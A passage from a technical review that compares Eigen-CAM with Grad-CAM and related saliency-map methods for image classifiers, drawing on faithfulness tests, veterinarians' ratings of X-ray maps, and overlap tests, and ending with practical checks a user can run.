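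The ranking of methods also depends on what replaces the removed pixels. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, Grad-CAM and an attention-based method consistently did best on deletion, but their order changed with the replacement method. The researchers settled on attention masking, which blocks the transformer's access to the removed patches and so needs no replacement pixels. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, similarly reports that the faithfulness of CAM methods isn't consistent across networks and configurations. A difference of one or two hundredths on a single test therefore doesn't reliably rank two methods.

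### Eigen-CAM and Grad-CAM on the same networks

Arrighi and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of the two methods. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-S50, a set of photographs in 50 categories with an outline of each labelled object. They trained with cross-entropy and with two contrastive losses, which pull together the features of images from the same class and push apart those of images from different classes. The contrastive networks don't produce class scores, so the researchers trained a linear layer on the finished features to supply them.

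Arrighi and colleagues took both maps from the last convolutional block and computed Grad-CAM for the predicted class. They measured faithfulness with pixel flipping, a form of deletion in which a smaller area under the curve means a more faithful map. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| | Cross-entropy | Supervised contrastive loss | Triplet loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
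| CIFAR-10, Eigen-CAM | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| ImageNet-S50, Grad-CAM | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| ImageNet-S50, Eigen-CAM | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

On CIFAR-10, the methods score almost the same. Its images are only 32 pixels wide, and the version of ResNet-18 usually used for them ends in a 4 × 4 grid, so two maps that both cover the object can't differ much. On ImageNet-S50, Grad-CAM is ahead by 0.01 with cross-entropy and by 0.03 with the contrastive losses. The gaps with the contrastive losses are larger than the variation between training runs, which was at most 0.01.

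It is not entirely clear whether higher or lower values are better. The formula in the paper integrates the fall in the score, which would make larger values better and put Eigen-CAM ahead on ImageNet-S50. But the text describes the area under the score itself, and lower values are better in both the text and the table. The two methods are close on either reading.

The training objective changes the results more than the choice of map does. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet-S50, switching from cross-entropy to the supervised contrastive loss lowers the area from 0.17 to 0.10. Arrighi and colleagues caution that the cross-entropy networks' maps may be no less faithful. Contrastive networks handle unusual images better, so pixel flipping may measure the faithfulness of their maps more reliably.

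The near tie fits the earlier argument that a dominant first component makes the predicted class's CAM resemble the Eigen-CAM map. But this resemblance may not have caused the tie, since two different maps of the same object can also have similar deletion curves. Measuring the first component's share of each CAM would help distinguish the two explanations.

With cross-entropy, the brightest point of the map lay inside the object's outline for 83% of the ImageNet-S50 images with Eigen-CAM and 84% with Grad-CAM. A map inverted because of the arbitrary sign would usually peak on the background, so inverted maps can't have been common in this experiment, even if the library centred the activations. They could still be common with other networks and images.

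Arrighi and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM does better overall, but their other measures are mixed. By their measure of complexity, Eigen-CAM maps were more compact than Grad-CAM maps in all six combinations of dataset and training objective. In five of the six, they also changed less when the researchers added slight noise to the image. Both properties make a map easier to read, but a map computed without the head can have them without being faithful.

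### Ratings by veterinarians

EigenGradCAM and Eigen-CAM came first and second among eleven methods in a comparison on X-rays of dogs, but it measured people's opinions of the maps rather than their faithfulness. Dusza, Banzato and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative evaluation of CAM methods for enhancing explainability in veterinary radiography*, trained a ResNet-18 to recognise nine findings and made all the maps with pytorch-grad-cam. Three veterinarians rated the colours and location of each map. The table shows average ratings for seven of the methods, overall and for an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) and two kinds of change in the lungs.

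| | All findings | Cardiomegaly | Alveolar pattern | Bronchial pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenGradCAM | 2.57 | 3.31 | 3.00 | 3.14 |
| Eigen-CAM | 2.52 | 3.11 | 3.25 | 3.17 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 2.51 | 2.47 | 2.50 | 2.81 |
| Score-CAM | 2.40 | 2.33 | 3.36 | 3.03 |
| HiResCAM | 2.18 | 2.67 | 1.81 | 2.44 |
| Grad-CAM | 2.07 | 2.11 | 2.11 | 2.31 |
| XGradCAM | 1.86 | 2.00 | 1.47 | 1.67 |

Dusza and colleagues found significant differences between methods only for the three findings in the table. Overall, EigenGradCAM leads Eigen-CAM by 0.05, while each method's ratings have a standard deviation of more than 1.2.

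The last three rows suggest how noisy the ratings are. With ResNet-18's head, each channel's gradient is the same at every position in the last block, so HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give the same map. XGradCAM does too, because it differs from Grad-CAM only in taking a weighted average of each channel's gradients. The three heatmaps should therefore have been identical, yet their overall ratings differ by up to 0.32, and their ratings for cardiomegaly by up to 0.67. Either the ratings are very noisy, or the maps came from an earlier layer or involved extra processing. An earlier layer is less likely, because the paper's discussion refers to the final 7 × 7 grid.

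Even a reliable preference for a map wouldn't show that the map is faithful. Domeniconi and colleagues give the example of a network that detects tumours by a small cross at the bottom of the X-ray. A map that highlights the cross is correct, but a clinician expecting to see the tumour would call it bad. Conversely, a map that highlights the heart looks right for cardiomegaly whether or not the network used the heart. Many of the X-rays also had several labels, and Eigen-CAM gives the same map for every label on a given X-ray.

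The veterinarians gave all eleven methods low average ratings, between 1.8 and 2.6 on a five-point scale. Dusza and colleagues conclude that none of the methods substantially improved the veterinarians' confidence in a diagnosis.

### Why the results differ

The choice of target class explains much of the conflict between studies. Arrighi and colleagues explained the predicted class, mostly on images with one main object, and Eigen-CAM nearly matched Grad-CAM. In *CAManim*, the target class was the cat but the map highlighted the dog, so the ROAD score was negative.

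Eigen-CAM's results also depend on the metric and on the sign of the map. It came last at preserving the network's output in Chung and Ying's segmentation tests, which kept every position where the map was above zero, so an inverted map kept the wrong part of the image. It did comparatively well in pixel flipping and in Karmani and colleagues' blurring test, which use only the ranking of the pixels.

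Domeniconi and colleagues applied the CAM methods at the end of each network's shallowest stage, where maps are finer but noisier. Most users of Eigen-CAM choose a layer near the end of the network, so the study's rankings may not hold for their maps.

### Comparing maps for different classes

Overlap tests measure how similar a method's maps for two classes are on the same image. *CASE* (2025), which proposes a contrastive explanation method, takes the k highest values in each map and counts the positions the two maps share. Eigen-CAM's formula doesn't include the class, so its overlap is 100% for every image, pair of classes and k, and running the test on it would only check the software for errors.

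Grad-CAM doesn't always do much better at distinguishing classes. *CASE* found that Grad-CAM and several other methods often produced nearly identical maps for a network's two most likely classes. On such images, Grad-CAM's theoretical advantage over Eigen-CAM has little practical effect.

Arrighi and colleagues seem to find the opposite. They measured the structural similarity (1 means identical) between the Grad-CAM maps for the predicted class and another class. It averaged between 0.20 and 0.34 on ImageNet-S50 and below 0.01 on CIFAR-10. The results probably differ because Arrighi and colleagues drew the other class at random, whereas *CASE* used the runner-up. The weights of the two most likely classes usually both align with the first singular vector, so the same component dominates both maps. A random class may have mostly negative contributions, which Grad-CAM's final ReLU removes.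 Its map can then be almost blank, so a low similarity doesn't prove that Grad-CAM found separate evidence for that class.

High overlap isn't always a fault, since the evidence for two dog breeds may lie on the same part of the dog. One can test whether the shared region explains the choice between them by removing it and checking whether the difference between the two logits changes.

The breast MRI study compared class-specific maps with maps made without a class. Grad-CAM and the attention-based method Gradient Attention Rollout did better with class information, while a third method, GMAR, hardly changed. This suggests that leaving out the class can reduce faithfulness even in medical images, where there are few classes, though the comparison didn't test Eigen-CAM.

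### Highlighting what the head cannot see

Some maps can be bright in places that have no effect on the output. One example is the photograph of grass and a bird, with rows (3, 0), (3, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0), when the head has no pooling and reads only the bird channel at the first two positions, with a weight of 1. The bird is at the third position, so the head doesn't read it, and the logit for "bird" is 0.

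Grad-CAM still highlights the bird, even though the head ignores it. The bird channel's gradients are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Grad-CAM multiplies their average, 0.5, by the bird's activation of 2, so the map is (0, 0, 1, 0). Eigen-CAM highlights the grass, which the head also ignores. If the bird's activation were 6, Eigen-CAM would also highlight the bird.

HiResCAM and uncentred EigenGradCAM avoid this error. If all the gradients at a position are zero, its row of the products G ⊙ A is zero, and so is any weighted sum of that row's entries. Centring subtracts the average row of the products, which is now m, so EigenGradCAM gives such a position the value −m·v1, which can be positive. The popular implementation centres the products, so its EigenGradCAM maps can highlight places that the head doesn't use.

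This problem can't arise in the last layer of a network with average pooling and one linear layer, but it can in VGG-16 and in earlier layers of many networks.

### Checks a user can run

These checks require little more than the stored activations and some extra passes through the network:

1. **Compute the captured share.** Use the same matrix as the map, centred or not. For the dog-and-cat photograph, the uncentred share is 44/68, or 65%, so a third of the squared activation is missing from the map. Check the gap between σ1² and σ2² as well, since a small gap can make the map unstable.

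2. **Display the second component.** In the same photograph, it is strongest on the cat, which the network predicts. If the head is average pooling and one linear layer, also compute v1·w and v2·w for the predicted class and multiply each by its singular value. This shows which component contributes more to the CAM.

3. **Look at both signs.** Plot the map before the software removes negative values, with one colour for positive values and another for negative ones. If the activations were centred, compute the ROAD score of the unclipped map too. A clearly negative score means that the opposite sign fits the class better. Choosing the sign this way uses the head and the class, so the score no longer tests a class-free map, and one should treat it as a fitted result.

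4. **Repeat the deletion test with a random head.** Since the Eigen-CAM map itself won't change, follow the logit of the class that each head ranks first as the test removes pixels. If the logit falls as quickly with the random head as with the trained one, the good score reflects the trunk's activations and says little about the trained network's decision. For EigenGradCAM, recompute the map for the random head's top class. If it hardly changes, the gradients have had little influence on it.

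5. **Compare with a centred blob.** Run ROAD on the same images with the blob that Choe and colleagues used as a baseline for localisation. Include small shares, such as 5% and 10%, so that the first steps remove less than the whole object. If Eigen-CAM doesn't clearly beat the blob, its score may come from the photographer's habit of putting the subject in the middle. The sum of all channels is a stricter baseline, because it shows whether the decomposition adds anything to plain activation strength.
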